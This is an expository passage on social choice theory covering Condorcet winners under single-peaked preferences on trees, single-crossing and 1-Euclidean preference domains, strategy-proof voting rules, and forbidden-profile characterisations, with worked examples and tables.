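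Buechel shows that such an alternative exists by using the total distance from an alternative to the voters' favourites, where distance is the number of links on the path and a favourite counts once for each voter who holds it. Moving from c to a neighbour y reduces the distance to every favourite on y's branch by one link and increases the distance to all the others by one. If that branch has more than half of the favourites, the total falls. An alternative with the smallest total therefore has no such branch, and is a weak Condorcet winner.

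The converse also holds. If no branch at c has more than half of the favourites, every step away from c moves further from at least half of them, so the total distance to the favourites never falls. The weak Condorcet winners are exactly the alternatives with the smallest total distance. Buechel traces this result to 1981 work by Richard Wendell and Richard McKelvey on preferences based purely on distance. It also holds for single-peaked preferences, even when voters do not rank alternatives by distance.

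Suppose that nine residents vote on seven sites, which lie on this network:

```
a           f
 \         /
  c — d — e
 /         \
b           g
```

Two residents have a as their favourite, two have b, one has d, two have f and two have g. The table shows how the favourites divide when we remove each site.

| Site | Voters whose favourite it is | Most favourites on one branch after removal | Total distance to favourites |
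|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 7 | 22 |
| b | 2 | 7 | 22 |
| c | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| d | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| e | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| f | 2 | 7 | 22 |
| g | 2 | 7 | 22 |

Half of nine is 4.5, so only d qualifies, and it is the Condorcet winner. Only one voter ranks d first, while each of the four leaves is the first choice of two voters. The walk between neighbours gives the same result. Starting at a, we move to c, which beats a by 7–2, and then to d, which beats c by 5–4. The walk stops at d because d also beats e by 5–4.

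If the resident who prefers d moves away, the eight remaining favourites are all at the leaves. Removing c or e splits the tree into branches with two, two and four favourites, and removing d splits it into two branches with four each. All three sites are now weak Condorcet winners, although nobody ranks any of them first.

Ties always follow this pattern. Suppose u and w are both weak Condorcet winners. The branch at u that contains w and the branch at w that contains u together cover the whole tree, and neither has more than half of the favourites. Each therefore has exactly half, and no favourite lies in both. So nobody's favourite lies strictly between u and w, and every alternative on the path between them is also a weak Condorcet winner.

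This pattern explains a result on networks where each point has one voter, who prefers nearer points. According to *Closeness Centrality via the Condorcet Principle* (2021), Telek proved in 2017 that a tree of this kind has either a Condorcet winner or two neighbours that tie with each other and beat every other point. Because every point is some voter's favourite, two weak Condorcet winners cannot have another point between them.

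Finding a winner also takes fewer questions than learning every voter's full ranking. Dey and Misra (2016), in *Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees*, count the questions of the form "do you prefer x to y?" that are needed when the tree is known. With m alternatives, m − 1 questions are enough to find a voter's favourite, since we can compare each new alternative with the best so far. Learning a voter's full ranking can take on the order of m log m questions.

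On a line, finding a weak Condorcet winner takes even fewer questions. A voter's choice between two neighbouring alternatives shows which side of the gap their favourite is on, so each question can halve the number of alternatives that could be the favourite. The number of questions per voter therefore grows only with the logarithm of m. This saving depends on the shape of the tree. Dey and Misra prove that if every alternative but one is a leaf, any method needs a number of questions per voter proportional to m.

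### Stars, and cycles below the winner

A star is a tree with a centre x and every other alternative attached directly to x as a leaf. A ranking is single-peaked on a star exactly when x comes first or second. A voter who ranks x first can put the leaves in any order. A voter whose favourite is a leaf must rank x second, because the top two alternatives have to be connected. The remaining leaves can then come in any order.

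If we remove the centre x, each leaf becomes a separate branch. So x is a weak Condorcet winner unless more than half of the voters have the same leaf as their favourite, in which case that leaf is the Condorcet winner. Suppose 40 of 100 voters favour a, 35 favour b and 25 favour c. Everybody ranks x second, so x beats a by 60–40, b by 65–35 and c by 75–25. If a had 51 supporters, a would be the Condorcet winner. If a had exactly 50, a and x would tie and both would be weak Condorcet winners. If b had the other 50, b would also be a weak Condorcet winner.

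The centre could be a compromise that everyone finds nearly ideal, or a site at the junction of all the roads. The condition requires voters to agree closely about the centre but almost not at all about the other alternatives, which can therefore form a majority cycle. For example, the votes xabc, xbca and xcab, which are the Condorcet profile with x added at the top, are single-peaked on a star with centre x. The winner is x, and a, b and c form a cycle below it.

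This is why neither proof for trees relies on the strict majority relation being transitive. Each shows that one alternative is unbeaten and leaves the order of the rest open. The cycle in this example also depends on voters who share a favourite but rank the other sites differently. Preferences based purely on distance could not produce these three votes, because all residents at x would rank the other sites the same way.

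Demange proved that lines are the only trees on which single-peakedness guarantees a transitive strict majority relation. On a line, single-peakedness implies value restriction, which makes the relation transitive. Any other tree has an alternative x with at least three neighbours, a, b and c. Suppose three voters begin their rankings with xabc, xbca and xcab. These four alternatives are connected, so each voter can complete the ranking by repeatedly adding an alternative next to one already ranked. The resulting preferences are single-peaked on the tree, but majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* (2015) contrasts this with single-crossing, which arranges the voters rather than the alternatives and gives a transitive strict majority relation even when the voters form a tree.

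The same votes show that single-peakedness on a tree is not hereditary. Deleting x leaves the Condorcet profile, which has no weak Condorcet winner and so cannot be single-peaked on any tree. If x is a building site that becomes unavailable after the vote, each remaining site loses to another in a majority vote.

A profile that is single-peaked on a tree stays so when we delete voters. It also stays so when we delete a leaf, because the rest of the tree remains connected, or an alternative with exactly two neighbours, because we can link those neighbours directly. Only deleting an alternative with three or more neighbours can destroy the property. Elkind and colleagues suggest studying the profiles that remain single-peaked on some tree whichever alternatives we delete. These profiles form a hereditary domain with a guaranteed weak Condorcet winner, so all of them are value-restricted.

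Being able to delete leaves safely also helps when we know the votes but not the tree. Peters and colleagues recount that Michael Trick published an efficient algorithm in 1989 that finds a suitable tree or determines that none exists. An alternative that some voter ranks last must be a leaf, because that voter's other alternatives have to be connected without it. Its neighbour must be an alternative that every voter ranks either above the leaf or, if the leaf is first, second. We can attach the leaf to such a neighbour, delete it from the votes and repeat. In the votes xabc, xbca and xcab, each of a, b and c comes last once, and x is the only possible neighbour for any of them, so the tree must be a star with x at the centre.

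### Why no ranking can be added

Demange proved that the set of all rankings that are single-peaked on a given tree cannot be enlarged without losing the guarantee of a weak Condorcet winner. If we add any other ranking, three voters who choose freely from the enlarged set can produce a profile without one.

The new ranking is not single-peaked on the tree, so it has a valley along some path. As on a line, the lowest-ranked alternative between the two ends of the valley ranks below both of its neighbours on the path. Call this alternative y, its higher-ranked neighbour x and its other neighbour z. The new ranking then orders these three alternatives as xzy, possibly with others in between.

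We combine it with two rankings from the original set, one beginning with zyx and the other with yxz. Both are possible because y lies directly between x and z, so the top one, top two and top three alternatives in each ranking form connected sets. The voters can add the remaining alternatives outwards from these three, as before.

| Comparison | New ranking (x, z, y) | zyx… | yxz… | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
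| x against z | x | z | x | x wins 2–1 |
| z against y | z | z | y | z wins 2–1 |
| y against x | x | y | y | y wins 2–1 |

Each of x, y and z loses to another of the three. Every other alternative loses to all three, because two voters rank x, y and z above everything else. The profile therefore has no weak Condorcet winner, wherever the new ranking places the other alternatives.

Adding a single ranking to the single-peaked rankings on a star can remove the guarantee of a weak Condorcet winner. Let the star have centre x and leaves a, b and c, and add the ranking abxc, in which x is third and forms a valley between a and b. With the votes abxc, bxac and xabc, a beats b, b beats x and x beats a, while c loses to all three.

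Maximality applies to one fixed tree at a time, and other sets of rankings can also guarantee a weak Condorcet winner. With three alternatives, every tree is a line, and single-peaked rankings never put its middle alternative last. The sets in which some alternative never comes first also guarantee a weak Condorcet winner, but no tree makes all their rankings single-peaked. However, Buechel proves that no network other than a tree guarantees a winner for all single-peaked profiles.

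### Trees and honest voting

A recent result uses strategy-proofness to identify the same sets of rankings. A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get an outcome they prefer by reporting a false ranking. For an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences on a known tree, choosing the Condorcet winner is strategy-proof. Suppose c wins when everyone is honest, but some voter prefers b. The majority that prefers c to b does not include this voter, so it remains a majority whatever the voter reports, and b cannot become the Condorcet winner.

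On a line, this rule belongs to a larger family. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates Hervé Moulin's 1980 theorem about rules that treat all voters equally and never choose an alternative when everyone prefers some other one. Such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it adds n − 1 fixed points to the n voters' favourites and chooses the median of them all. With an odd number of voters, placing half the fixed points at each end of the line gives the ordinary median. Placing them all at the left end gives the leftmost favourite.

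*A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) takes the rules that choose the leftmost or rightmost favourite on a line and extends them to trees. The paper defines one "extreme rule" for each leaf. The rule finds the smallest connected part of the tree that contains every voter's favourite, and chooses the alternative in that part closest to the leaf. On a star where the voters' favourites are two leaves, a and b, this part consists of a, b and the centre. The rule for a chooses a, the rule for b chooses b, and the rule for any other leaf chooses the centre.

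Their theorem concerns sets of rankings in which every alternative comes first at least once. All the extreme rules on a given tree are strategy-proof for such a set if and only if every ranking in it is single-peaked on that tree.

Adding one voter's favourite to the others' either leaves the outcome unchanged or moves it along the path towards the rule's leaf. If that voter is honest, the outcome is the point where the path from his or her favourite joins this path. Any other outcome the voter could bring about lies beyond that point, and a voter with single-peaked preferences likes it less, so single-peakedness is sufficient.

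For the converse, suppose one ranking in the set is not single-peaked on the tree. A voter with this ranking has a favourite t and prefers some a to an alternative b between t and a. Choose a leaf on the far side of a from b, or a itself if it is a leaf, and let all the other voters rank b first. If the voter is honest, the favourites are t and b, and the rule for that leaf chooses b. If the voter instead reports a ranking with a at the top, the favourites are a and b, and the rule chooses a, which the voter prefers to b.

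Extreme rules do not depend on how many voters share a favourite. If 99 voters rank b first and one ranks a first, the rule for leaf a still chooses a, although b is the Condorcet winner. Bhattacharya and Pramanik's theorem therefore tests whether a set of rankings fits a particular tree, and a set can fail the test while still guaranteeing a weak Condorcet winner. One example is the set abc, bac, cba and cab, tested on a line with b in the middle. Since c never comes second, the set is value-restricted and guarantees a weak Condorcet winner. But cab is not single-peaked on the line. If all the other voters rank b first, a voter with this ranking can report abc and change the outcome of the rule for leaf a from b to a. Demange's result does not apply because the set lacks bca, one of the four rankings that are single-peaked on the line. Adding bca would complete the Condorcet profile of abc,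 bca and cab.

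## Single-crossing and 1-Euclidean preferences

Single-peakedness assumes an order on the alternatives, while single-crossing assumes an order on the voters. A profile is single-crossing if we can line up the voters so that, as we move along the line, the preference between any two alternatives changes at most once. The voters who prefer one alternative then all stand on one side, and those who prefer the other stand on the other side, with one side empty if everyone agrees.

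Chen, Pruhs and Woeginger (2015), in *The one-dimensional Euclidean domain*, trace single-crossing to Samuel Karlin's work in applied mathematics in the 1960s. The economists James Mirrlees and Kevin Roberts applied it to income taxes in the 1970s, and Paul Rothstein later studied what it implies for majority voting. In the tax example, voters are ordered by income. If a voter prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, then every poorer voter should too, because poorer voters pay less for the same public services.

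A simple model makes this exact. Suppose that at tax rate t, a voter with income y keeps (1 − t)y and receives public services worth B(t), the same amount for everyone. The voter prefers a higher rate t to a lower rate s when (1 − t)y + B(t) is greater than (1 − s)y + B(s), which means that

y < (B(t) − B(s)) / (t − s).

The right-hand side is the same for all voters, so each pair of rates has one threshold income. Voters who earn less than the threshold prefer the higher rate, and those who earn more prefer the lower rate. If no voter's income equals a threshold, the profile is single-crossing, whatever the values of B.

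Suppose five voters choose between tax rates of 10% (a), 20% (b), 30% (c) and 40% (d), which pay for services worth 3, 4, 9 and 11 thousand euros per voter. Going from 10% to 20% adds little, perhaps because the extra revenue pays for only part of a hospital. The table shows what each rate is worth to each voter, in thousands of euros.

| Income | a (10%) | b (20%) | c (30%) | d (40%) | Ranking |
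|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 14.6 | 15.8 | dcba |
| 15 | 16.5 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 20.0 | dcab |
| 28 | 28.2 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 27.8 | cadb |
| 40 | 39.0 | 36.0 | 37.0 | 35.0 | acbd |
| 90 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 65.0 | abcd |

These preferences are not single-peaked on any line, because a, b and d each come last for some voter, and only the two alternatives at the ends of a line can come last when preferences are single-peaked. Black's median voter theorem therefore does not apply, even though the alternatives are tax rates, which have an obvious order.

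### The middle voter's ranking

Rothstein's representative voter theorem (1991) states that if a single-crossing profile has an odd number of voters, the middle voter's ranking is the majority ranking. Suppose there are 2k + 1 voters and the middle one prefers a to b. The order of a and b changes at most once along the line, so on at least one side of the middle voter, all k voters also prefer a to b. Together with the middle voter, they form a majority. This holds for every pair, so the majority ranking is the same as the middle voter's.

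In the tax example, the middle voter earns 28 thousand and has the ranking cadb. The pairwise votes give the same order.

| Comparison | Threshold income | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% against 20% | 10 | 10% wins 4–1 |
| 10% against 30% | 30 | 30% wins 3–2 |
| 10% against 40% | 26.7 | 10% wins 3–2 |
| 20% against 30% | 50 | 30% wins 4–1 |
| 20% against 40% | 35 | 40% wins 3–2 |
| 30% against 40% | 20 | 30% wins 3–2 |

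The majority ranking is 30%, 10%, 40%, 20%, so 30% is the Condorcet winner. With single-peaked preferences, there may be no voter who holds the majority ranking, because the median voter can change when we delete an alternative. In a single-crossing profile, the order of the voters does not depend on the alternatives, so the median voter stays the same.

With an even number of voters, say 2k, the middle voters are k and k + 1. If both prefer a to b, so does everyone on at least one side of them, so a gets at least k + 1 votes and beats b. If they disagree, preferences switch between them, and a and b tie with k votes each. One alternative therefore beats another exactly when both middle voters prefer it.

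The strict majority relation is therefore transitive, because it consists of the preferences that the two middle voters share. Each middle voter's favourite is also a weak Condorcet winner, since that voter ranks nothing above it. If the two have the same favourite, it is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise, there may be other weak Condorcet winners. For example, if the middle voters have the rankings axb and bxa, then x ties with both a and b.

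Suppose the richest voter leaves the tax example. The middle voters are now those with incomes of 15 and 28 thousand, whose favourites are 40% and 30%. These two rates tie 2–2 and are the only weak Condorcet winners. The 10% rate ties with 40% but loses to 30% by 3–1, because both middle voters prefer 30% to 10%.

A single-crossing profile stays single-crossing when any voter or alternative is removed, because a removal cannot make any pair of alternatives change order more often. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) notes that copying a voter also preserves the property, since the copy can be placed next to the original. The paper therefore treats the rankings in a single-crossing profile as a set from which voters may choose freely. If any number of voters pick from the five rankings in the tax example, the resulting profile is still single-crossing and has a weak Condorcet winner.

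Letting the middle voter decide is also strategy-proof. If something observable such as income determines the order, nobody can change who is in the middle by misreporting a ranking. The rule is still strategy-proof in the more permissive setting that Elkind and colleagues consider, where a false ranking may move a voter to another position in the order. Alejandro Saporiti showed in 2009 that the rule belongs to a family much like Moulin's for single-peaked preferences, except that the fixed points must be alternatives that come first in at least one permitted ranking.

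### Finding the order of the voters

Incomes are often unknown, so we may have to recover the order of the voters from their votes. If all the rankings are different, only one order is single-crossing, apart from its reverse. We can find it by counting the pairs of alternatives on which each voter disagrees with the voter at one end. Once a pair has switched along the order, it stays switched, so the count rises from one voter to the next. In the tax example, the five voters disagree with the poorest on 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6 pairs.

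Elkind and colleagues use such counts in an algorithm that works without specifying which voter is at the end of the order. It compares every voter with two fixed voters whose rankings differ, and takes time proportional to nm log m for n voters and m alternatives. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) reduces this to nm√(log m).

If no order works, a small group of voters is always enough to show it. Robert Bredereck, Jiehua Chen and Gerhard Woeginger proved in 2013 that a profile is single-crossing unless it contains one of two patterns:

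- Three voters each disagree with both of the others on some pair of alternatives. Each of the three would have to stand at one end of the group, but there are only two ends.
- Four voters order two pairs of alternatives in all four possible ways, as in the votes abcd, abdc, bacd and badc. Each pair divides the voters two against two, so the first two voters in the line would have to agree on both pairs, and no two of the four do.

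The three-voter pattern involves at most six alternatives and the four-voter pattern at most four. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* uses this to find a pattern quickly. If we divide the alternatives into seven groups, at least one group contains none of the pattern's alternatives, so we can discard that group and repeat.

### Voters on a tree

Voters can be arranged on a tree instead of a line, just as alternatives can. A profile is single-crossing on a tree if we can place the voters at the points of the tree so that, for any two alternatives a and b on which voters disagree, removing a single link separates those who prefer a to b from those who prefer b to a. The voters who prefer a to b then form a connected part of the tree.

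Four voters with the rankings acbd, abcd, abdc and bacd give an example:

```
acbd — abcd — abdc
         |
        bacd
```

Each outer voter's ranking swaps two neighbouring alternatives in the central voter's ranking. The link to acbd separates the voters who disagree on b and c, the link to abdc those who disagree on c and d, and the link to bacd those who disagree on a and b. All four voters agree on the other three pairs. The profile is not single-crossing on a line, because each outer voter disagrees with everyone else on some pair, so all three would have to be at the line's two ends.

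Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2014) show in *The single-crossing property on a tree* that every tree can arise in this way. To attach a new voter to a tree that already does, we give them the same ranking as the voter they are attached to. We then choose an existing alternative and add a new one next to it in every ranking, just above it for the new voter and just below it for everyone else. The new link separates the new voter from the others, who rank these two alternatives in the opposite order. Against any third alternative, every voter ranks the new alternative as they rank the old one.

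The representative voter theorem still holds. A tree has no middle position to count towards, so we instead look for a voter who belongs to every majority. Whenever a beats b, the voters who prefer a to b form a connected part of the tree containing more than half of the voters, so any two such parts share a voter.

If every two parts in a collection of connected parts of a tree share a point, then all of them share a point. This is called the Helly property. To prove it, choose any point of the tree as the root. Call the point of each part closest to the root its top, and let C be a part whose top t is furthest from the root. Let D be any other part, and let z be a point that C and D share. The path from the root to z passes through t, because it can enter C only there. It also passes through the top of D, which is no further from the root than t. So t lies on the path from the top of D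 to z. Since D is connected and contains both ends of this path, it contains t. D could be any other part, so t belongs to every part.

The voter at t agrees with every majority decision. If the number of voters is odd, there are no ties, so this voter's ranking is the majority ranking. If it is even, the voter's favourite is still a weak Condorcet winner, because an alternative could beat it only if this voter also preferred that alternative. Clearwater and colleagues also prove that the strict majority relation is transitive for any number of voters, even if the voters choose freely among the rankings on the tree.

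In the example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats d, each by 3–1, and the other comparisons are unanimous. The majority ranking is therefore abcd, the central voter's ranking. The representative voter is not always the one with the most links. If three more voters with the ranking bacd join, four of the seven voters hold that ranking, so it becomes the majority ranking.

Single-crossing on a tree is not hereditary. Deleting the central voter leaves the votes acbd, abdc and bacd. These are not single-crossing on any tree, because a tree with three points is a line and none of these voters can be placed between the other two. The majority ranking is still abcd, although no remaining voter holds it, so the deletion removes the representative voter but not the Condorcet winner. Deleting voters can never create a majority cycle here, because the remaining rankings come from a set that allows none.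 Clearwater and colleagues prove that a profile stays single-crossing on a tree after every possible deletion only if it is single-crossing on a line.

Dey (2018), in *Recognizing and Eliciting Weakly Single Crossing Profiles on Trees*, studies the profiles that such deletions leave behind. Each has a unique smallest set of rankings that must be added to make it single-crossing on a tree again. For the profile consisting of acbd, abdc and bacd, this set contains only abcd. Dey gives an efficient algorithm that finds the set or determines that none exists.

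Preferences over taxes can depend on more than income. Clearwater and colleagues mention child subsidies, which give voters with more children a reason to prefer higher taxes than others with the same income. This example supports going beyond a line, but if income and family size vary independently, the voters form a grid, which has loops and so is not a tree. In 2012, Gabrielle Demange extended single-crossing to median graphs, which include both trees and grids. In a median graph, for any three points, exactly one point lies on a shortest path between each pair. According to Dey, the majority relation remains transitive when preferences are single-crossing on a median graph.

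### Placing voters and alternatives on the same line

A profile is 1-Euclidean if the voters and alternatives can be placed on a line so that each voter prefers the nearer of any two alternatives. For example, beachgoers have such preferences over ice-cream stands if everyone walks to the nearest open stand. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Harold Hotelling's 1929 article on competition. The psychologist Clyde Coombs studied it from 1950 under the name "unidimensional unfolding". Folding the line at a voter's position puts the alternatives in the order of that voter's ranking, and the task is to unfold many such rankings into one line.

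Suppose two alternatives are at positions a and b, with a to the left of b. A voter to the left of the midpoint (a + b)/2 prefers the alternative at a, and a voter to the right prefers the one at b. No voter is exactly at a midpoint, because rankings have no ties.

Every 1-Euclidean profile is single-crossing. As we go through the voters from left to right, their preference between any two alternatives a and b can change only at the midpoint between a and b, which we pass once.

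Every 1-Euclidean profile is also single-peaked when the alternatives are ordered by position. Suppose a, b and c lie in that order from left to right. A voter at b or to its left is nearer to b than to c, and a voter to the right of b is nearer to b than to a. So no voter ranks b below both a and c, which is the condition for single-peakedness.

Suppose a is at 0, b at 2 and c at 5. The midpoint between a and b is 1, between a and c is 2.5, and between b and c is 3.5. Voters left of 1 have the ranking abc, those between 1 and 2.5 have bac, those between 2.5 and 3.5 have bca, and those right of 3.5 have cba. These are the four rankings that are single-peaked on this line.

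With more alternatives, the distances between them matter. Let a, b, c and d lie on the line in that order. A voter with the ranking bcda prefers b to c and d to a, so the voter must be to the left of the midpoint of b and c and to the right of the midpoint of a and d, which requires a + d < b + c. A voter with the ranking cbad requires a + d > b + c. Both rankings are single-peaked on this line, but they cannot both occur with the same positions of the alternatives.

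### Single-peaked and single-crossing, but not 1-Euclidean

A profile can be both single-peaked and single-crossing without being 1-Euclidean, because its rankings can place conflicting requirements on the distances between voters and alternatives. Coombs published an example with 16 voters and six alternatives in 1964, but three voters are enough, with the rankings bcdeaf, decbaf and defcba.

The profile is single-peaked on the line abcdef, since each voter's top k alternatives are consecutive on that line for every k. It is also single-crossing in the order given, since no pair of alternatives changes order more than once. Between the first two voters, b changes places with c, d and e, and c changes places with d and e. Between the last two, f moves above a, b and c.

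Only this line and its reverse work. The alternatives a and f must be at the ends, because some voter ranks each of them last. The third voter's top three are d, e and f, so d and e lie next to f, followed by c and then b. The first voter's top three are b, c and d, so d rather than e is next to c.

Now suppose that positions exist, with a furthest to the left. Each voter lies between two midpoints, which gives the following inequalities.

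| Voter | Preferences used | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| bcdeaf | e over a, b over c | a + e < b + c |
| decbaf | d over c, a over f | c + d < a + f |
| defcba | f over b, d over e | b + f < d + e |

Adding the three inequalities gives a + b + c + d + e + f on both sides, so the sum would have to be less than itself. The profile is therefore not 1-Euclidean.

The profile still has a Condorcet winner. The middle voter's ranking is decbaf, so d beats every other alternative. Either single-peakedness or single-crossing is enough to guarantee a Condorcet winner, without any condition on distances.

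Chen and Grottke (2018), in *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles*, prove that no smaller example exists. Every single-peaked profile with two voters is 1-Euclidean. Their algorithm takes the alternatives that each voter ranks at least as high as the other's favourite, places them between the two voters, and then adds the remaining alternatives further out. For up to five alternatives, they used a computer program to list every profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing and to find positions for each. Deleting any one voter or alternative from the example above therefore leaves a 1-Euclidean profile.

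### No finite list of forbidden profiles

Small forbidden patterns characterise several of the conditions so far. A profile is value-restricted exactly when it does not contain the Condorcet profile, and single-crossing exactly when it contains neither of Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger's two patterns. Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer found two such patterns for single-peakedness. In the first, three voters each rank a different member of a triple last among the three. In the second, two voters rank some a, b and c in opposite orders, with b in the middle, and both prefer a fourth alternative to b.

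Chen and colleagues prove that no finite list of forbidden substructures characterizes 1-Euclidean preferences. Their three-voter example, with the votes cbadef, cdbefa and edcfba, points to the reason. These votes again fit only the line abcdef. The first voter prefers c to b and a to d, so b + c < a + d, where each letter stands for that alternative's position on the line. The distance from a to b is therefore shorter than the distance from c to d. Similarly, the third voter's ranking makes the distance from c to d shorter than that from e to f, and the second voter's makes the distance from e to f shorter than that from a to b. These three requirements contradict each other, so the votes are not 1-Euclidean.

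A circle of this kind can be as long as we like. For every k ≥ 2, Chen and colleagues construct a profile with 2k voters and 4k alternatives, which form 2k neighbouring pairs. Each voter's preferences require one pair to be closer together than the next. Here is the profile for k = 2, in which the eight alternatives must lie in alphabetical order.

| Voter | Preferences used | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
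| dcebafgh | e over b, a over f | a–b shorter than e–f |
| defcbagh | f over c, d over e | e–f shorter than c–d |
| fegdchba | g over d, c over h | c–d shorter than g–h |
| fedcbgha | h over a, b over g | g–h shorter than a–b |

The four requirements cannot all hold together. Removing any one voter breaks the circle. The longest part of the proof gives explicit positions for each possible deletion, which shows that the remaining voters fit on a line.

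Suppose a finite list of forbidden profiles characterized 1-Euclidean preferences, and let t be the largest number of voters in any profile on the list. Take one of the constructed profiles with more than t voters. It is not 1-Euclidean, so it must contain a forbidden profile, and at least one voter is not part of that forbidden profile. Removing this voter leaves the forbidden profile intact. But the remaining voters' preferences are 1-Euclidean, which is a contradiction.

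An infinite list of forbidden profiles does exist. Being 1-Euclidean is hereditary, because deleting a voter or an alternative leaves the other positions unchanged, and we can define any hereditary domain by forbidding all the profiles outside it, though such a list has little practical use. Chen and colleagues wrote that they had no idea what the complete set of minimal forbidden profiles would look like, and Elkind and colleagues list describing it explicitly as an open problem.

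### Testing for positions on a line

Linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, provides an efficient test that doesn't need a finite list of forbidden profiles. Such a list would have given a simple test, since we could check every small group of voters and alternatives for a forbidden profile.

If we know the order of the alternatives on the line, each voter's preference between two alternatives gives one linear inequality. When a is to the left of b, a voter at position v who prefers a has v < (a + b)/2, and one who prefers b has v > (a + b)/2. The three-voter example has 15 pairs of alternatives and so 45 of these inequalities, plus those that keep the alternatives in order. Linear programs normally do not allow strict inequalities, but we can require each one to hold with a margin of 1, because we can stretch the line for any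 solution until every margin is at least 1.

A profile can be single-peaked for several orders of the alternatives but 1-Euclidean for only some of them. Elkind and colleagues give the example of the votes bcad and cbda. For the order abcd, we can put a at −4, b at −1, c at 1 and d at 4, with each voter at his or her favourite. The votes are also single-peaked for the order dbca, but no positions in that order work. The first voter would have to be to the left of the second because of their preferences between b and c, and to the right because of their preferences between a and d.

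Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1994 how to test whether a profile is 1-Euclidean. A voter far to the left of all the alternatives would rank them from left to right, and a voter far to the right would rank them in reverse. So a 1-Euclidean profile must remain single-crossing when we add this left-to-right order as the first vote and its reverse as the last. Doignon and Falmagne proved that every profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing has an order that meets this condition. If the profile is 1-Euclidean, any such order can be used to place the voters and alternatives on a line. It is therefore enough to find one such order and solve one linear program for the positions.

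Their article used the vocabulary of psychology, and two later articles by economists and computer scientists did not cite it when they presented algorithms for the same problem. All three methods rely on linear programming. Whether a purely combinatorial method exists is an open question, and Elkind and colleagues suggest that the absence of a finite list may make finding one less likely.

In a plane, preferences based on distance no longer guarantee a weak Condorcet winner. For example, a, b and c could be the corners of an equilateral triangle, with one voter near each corner. If the voter near a is slightly closer to b than to c, the voter near b slightly closer to c than to a, and the voter near c slightly closer to a than to b, their votes are abc, bca and cab, which form the Condorcet profile.

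Testing whether a profile fits in a plane is also much harder. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2025) cites a proof by Dominik Peters that the problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Some profiles that fit require coordinates whose number of digits grows exponentially with the size of the profile. Many profiles that do not fit are easier to identify because they contain a simple forbidden configuration that a program can find quickly.

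## Which domains contain which, and how the guarantee carries over

Any guarantee that holds for a domain also holds for every domain inside it. Because of the inclusions among these conditions, two proofs are enough, one for value restriction and one for single-peakedness on a tree.

### Single-peaked and single-crossing preferences

The 1-Euclidean domain is the narrowest of these. 1-Euclidean preferences are both single-peaked and single-crossing, because positions on a line put both the alternatives and the voters in order. The votes bcdeaf, decbaf and defcba together are single-peaked and single-crossing but not 1-Euclidean.

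Neither single-peakedness nor single-crossing implies the other. The votes abcd, abdc, bacd and badc are single-peaked on the line cbad, but they are not single-crossing because they form the forbidden four-voter pattern from the earlier example. They are not single-crossing on a tree either. The tree would have to link the first voter to the second and the third to the fourth, because each pair ranks a and b the same way. It would also have to link the first to the third and the second to the fourth, because each of those pairs ranks c and d the same way. These four links form a loop, which a tree cannot contain.

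Single-crossing votes need not be single-peaked on any tree. Elkind and colleagues give the example of abc, cab and cba, which are single-crossing in that order. Every tree on three alternatives is a line, and votes are single-peaked on it only if nobody ranks the middle alternative last. Here each alternative comes last in one vote, so this condition fails whichever alternative is in the middle.

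In these three votes, no voter ranks b first. If every alternative is ranked first by some voter, single-crossing does imply single-peakedness, and the first voter's ranking can serve as the line of alternatives. Suppose the first voter ranks a above b and b above c, but some later voter violates single-peakedness by preferring both a and c to b. Some voter ranks b first. That voter agrees with the first voter that b is better than c, and so must come before the later voter, who disagrees. But then the preference between a and b changes twice in the voter order, from a to b and back to a, which single-crossing does not allow.

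Elkind and colleagues also report a converse. Every profile that is both single-peaked and single-crossing can be obtained by deleting voters from a single-crossing profile in which each alternative is some voter's favourite. The earlier tax example is single-crossing but not single-peaked, and nobody's favourite rate was 20%. No voter with that favourite could be added while keeping the profile single-crossing, because all four rates would then be some voter's favourite and the preferences would have to be single-peaked.

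### From worst-restriction to a tree

Every profile that is single-peaked on a line is also worst-restricted and single-peaked on a tree. The converse fails for the votes adbc and cdba, which belong to both broader domains. They are not single-peaked on a line, because they are the earlier votes abcd and dbca with the alternatives renamed, and those are not. They are single-peaked on a star with centre d, because both voters rank d second.

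More generally, every worst-restricted profile is single-peaked on some tree. To build the tree, let z be an alternative that some voter ranks last. Let i be a voter who ranks z at least as high as anyone else does, and let x be i's favourite apart from z. If i ranks some other alternative y below z, then i ranks y last among x, y and z, while another voter ranks z last among the three. So by worst-restriction, nobody ranks x last among them.

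Now suppose a voter j ranks z above x. To keep x from coming last, j must rank x above every other alternative that i ranks below z. This leaves two cases:

- If i ranks z first, then j ranks x above all the remaining alternatives. So j ranks z first and x second.
- If i does not rank z first, then i ranks x above z. But j ranks below z everything that i does, and x as well. So j ranks z higher than i does, which contradicts the choice of i.

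Every voter therefore either ranks x above z or ranks z first and x second. Trick's algorithm requires this condition to attach z to x as a leaf. Deleting z leaves a worst-restricted profile, so we can repeat the step until the tree is complete.

*An axiomatic framework from splitting and merging in MAT-labeled graphs* (Tran, Tran and Tsujie, 2026) lists the maximal worst-restricted sets of rankings on four alternatives, meaning those that cannot be enlarged and stay worst-restricted. Up to renaming the alternatives, there are only two. One is the set of all rankings that are single-peaked on a line. The other consists of acbd, cabd, bacd, abcd, badc, abdc, adbc and dabc, which are all single-peaked on a star with centre a because a comes first or second in each. The star also allows acdb, but adding it would violate worst-restriction, because each of b, c and d would then come last among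 the three in some ranking.

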